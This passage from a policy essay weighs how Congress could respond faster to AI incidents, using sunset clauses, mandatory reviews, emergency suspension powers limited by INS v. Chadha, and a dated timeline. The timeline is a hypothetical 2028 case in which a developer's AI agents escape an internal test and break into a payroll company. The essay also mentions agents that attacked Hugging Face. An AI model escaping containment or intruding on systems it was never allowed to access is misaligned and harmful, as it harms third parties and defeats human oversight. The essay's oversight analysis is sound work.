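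A permanent team could also prepare before an incident. Staff who had studied how developers run large groups of agents might have advised House Democrats in August to ask how many agents had attacked Hugging Face, instead of about a single agent. Hiring such staff would be difficult, but even five or ten specialists would help a committee that has none.

### Laws that expire or require a review

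Some laws contain an expiry date, often called a sunset clause, and others require a review by a certain date. Either provision can shorten the delay between discovering that a law is outdated and changing it, because legislators do not have to find time for the subject first.

Expiry dates usually force legislatures to make a decision, which is usually to renew. In the Patriot Act of 2001, Congress set 16 surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in March 2006, and repeatedly extended the other two until they lapsed in March 2020.

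The British Parliament set most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act 2020 to expire after two years and required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep them. MPs renewed the powers at each of the three reviews. The first debate lasted 90 minutes, and the third ended without a counted vote. MPs could not use these votes to keep some powers and reject others, so the reviews gave them little chance to correct the law.

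Congress also ignores some deadlines. It authorizes many programmes for a fixed period but often keeps funding them after the authorization lapses, so the deadline has little force. The Congressional Budget Office counted $516 billion of such spending for 2024. Executive reviews can also slip. The European Commission, for example, missed its first annual check of the AI Act's lists in August 2025.

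Texas has done better. Since 1977 the law has given most state agencies an expiry date, usually every 12 years. A commission of legislators and members of the public, with its own staff, reviews each agency before then and recommends whether to keep it. Texas has abolished dozens of agencies this way and changed many more. About a dozen other states had repealed or suspended similar laws by 1990, partly because the reviews cost too much for what they achieved.

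Reviews seem to work best when someone is assigned to do them and missing the deadline has consequences. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has a permanent service that checks whether the government has carried out parliament's laws, according to the Law Library of Congress. An AI committee could give its staff the same task.

An expiry date could also remove a useful safeguard by accident. If Congress were deadlocked when a reporting law expired, developers could stop reporting. To avoid this, Congress could make the duty to report permanent and put an expiry date only on the parts that become outdated fastest, such as computing thresholds. If those parts expired, the agency could set temporary replacements until Congress voted again.

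### Acting first and getting approval later

In an emergency, even a fast legislature may be too slow. Parliament can let ministers act at once and require them to get its approval afterwards. This nearly eliminates the stage between passing a law and applying it, because the general law already exists.

Ministers used such a power in England during the pandemic. Under a public health act of 1984, urgent regulations take effect immediately but lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approve them. The 28 days exclude any period when Parliament is away for more than four days. The health secretary signed England's first lockdown rules on 26 March 2020, the day after Parliament had left for Easter. The Commons approved them 39 days later, on 4 May, and the Lords did so the following week. Ministers had amended the rules before either vote.

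By then, rejecting the rules would have meant ending a lockdown the country had been following for weeks. MPs could not amend the rules either. After complaints from its own backbenchers and the Speaker, the government promised on 30 September 2020 that, wherever possible, it would hold votes before significant national rules took effect. The Commons voted on the November lockdown the day before it began. Approval afterwards was therefore sometimes a matter of convenience. A well-drafted power would allow it only when a minister could explain why a vote could not come first.

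American law limits what Congress can do here. The atomic committee's 30-day rule relied on a legislative veto, a procedure that let one or both chambers cancel an executive decision without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled against such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, whose student visa had expired, to stay in the United States. A statute let either chamber cancel such a decision, and the House did so in 1975.

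The Court held that the House had legislated, because its vote altered Chadha's legal rights. Under the Constitution, legislation must pass both chambers and then go to the president to sign or veto. A vote of one chamber fails both requirements, and a resolution of both chambers that never reaches the president fails the second. The European Parliament can block a delegated act on its own, but Congress could not give the House of Representatives the same power over an American AI regulator.

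Congress can still require an agency to report a decision and wait before acting, which gives members time to object or pass a law. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress can gain similar influence through the reports that accompany spending bills. But if the president supports a decision, Congress generally needs two-thirds of each chamber to reverse it by law. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

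A better method is to make the executive's order expire unless Congress passes a law to extend it, so that Congress can end the order by doing nothing. However, a necessary order could lapse because Congress was deadlocked or in recess. In September 2026 the House left for a recess that lasted through the midterm elections, so an order issued at the start of it could have expired before members returned. Congress could reduce this risk by allowing one extension based on new evidence, much as the FRONTIER Act would allow renewals, or by requiring leaders to recall members for a vote.

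### The five designs in one incident

Suppose Congress has adopted all five designs by 2028. It has a joint committee on AI with subpoena power, its own technical staff and the right to send bills to both chambers. Developers must report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of discovering them. The department must tell the committee within another 48 hours and publish a summary 30 days after that. The commerce secretary can suspend work on a model for 45 days, but only Congress can extend the suspension.

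On 1 February 2028 a developer's agents escape from an internal test and break into a company that runs payrolls.

| Date in 2028 | Days since break-in | Event | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | 0 | Agents break into the payroll company | – |
| 8 February | 7 | The developer discovers the break-in | – |
| 11 February | 10 | The developer reports it to the Commerce Department | Notification |
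| 13 February | 12 | The department tells the committee in confidence | Notification |
| 14 February | 13 | The secretary suspends work on the model | Emergency power |
| 25 February | 24 | Staff finish a first analysis of the logs, which the committee has subpoenaed | Technical staff and committee |
| 14 March | 42 | The department publishes its summary | Notification |
| 15 March | 43 | The developer testifies in public | Committee |
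| 22 March | 50 | The committee sends the same bill to both chambers | Committee |
| 30 March | 58 | The order lapses unless Congress has extended it | Emergency power |

The Senate held its hearing on the Hugging Face attack 81 days after the attack began, and OpenAI did not take part. Under the proposals, the committee would question the developer on day 43, after its staff had read the logs. Members would learn of the break-in on day 12, two days later than OpenAI told the public in July 2026. The notification rule would make more difference in a case like the Medicare breach, which the Australian public learned about after 97 days.

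The timetable is optimistic in several places. The developer might challenge the subpoena in court, or argue that the break-in does not meet the legal definition of a serious incident. The secretary might decide not to issue an order. The committee would know about that decision by mid-February and could object, but it could not issue the order itself.

Congress would have eight days to pass the bill before the order lapsed. After the committee's report on the 737 MAX, legislation took 102 days. The president could also veto the bill, and work on the model could then resume even though majorities in both chambers wanted it to stop. If the order instead continued until Congress ended it, a veto of the bill ending it would keep the model suspended. When drafting the power, Congress would have to decide whether it would be worse to let work resume wrongly or to keep it suspended wrongly.

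The table omits the expiry clause because the clause would take effect later. If the law's definition of a serious incident expired on 31 December 2029, Congress would have to revisit it 21 months after the order lapsed. Congress would by then have the payroll case and any others on record, and might correct a definition that the developer had exploited.

None of the five designs would shorten the first week, when the agents were inside the payroll company's systems and neither company knew.
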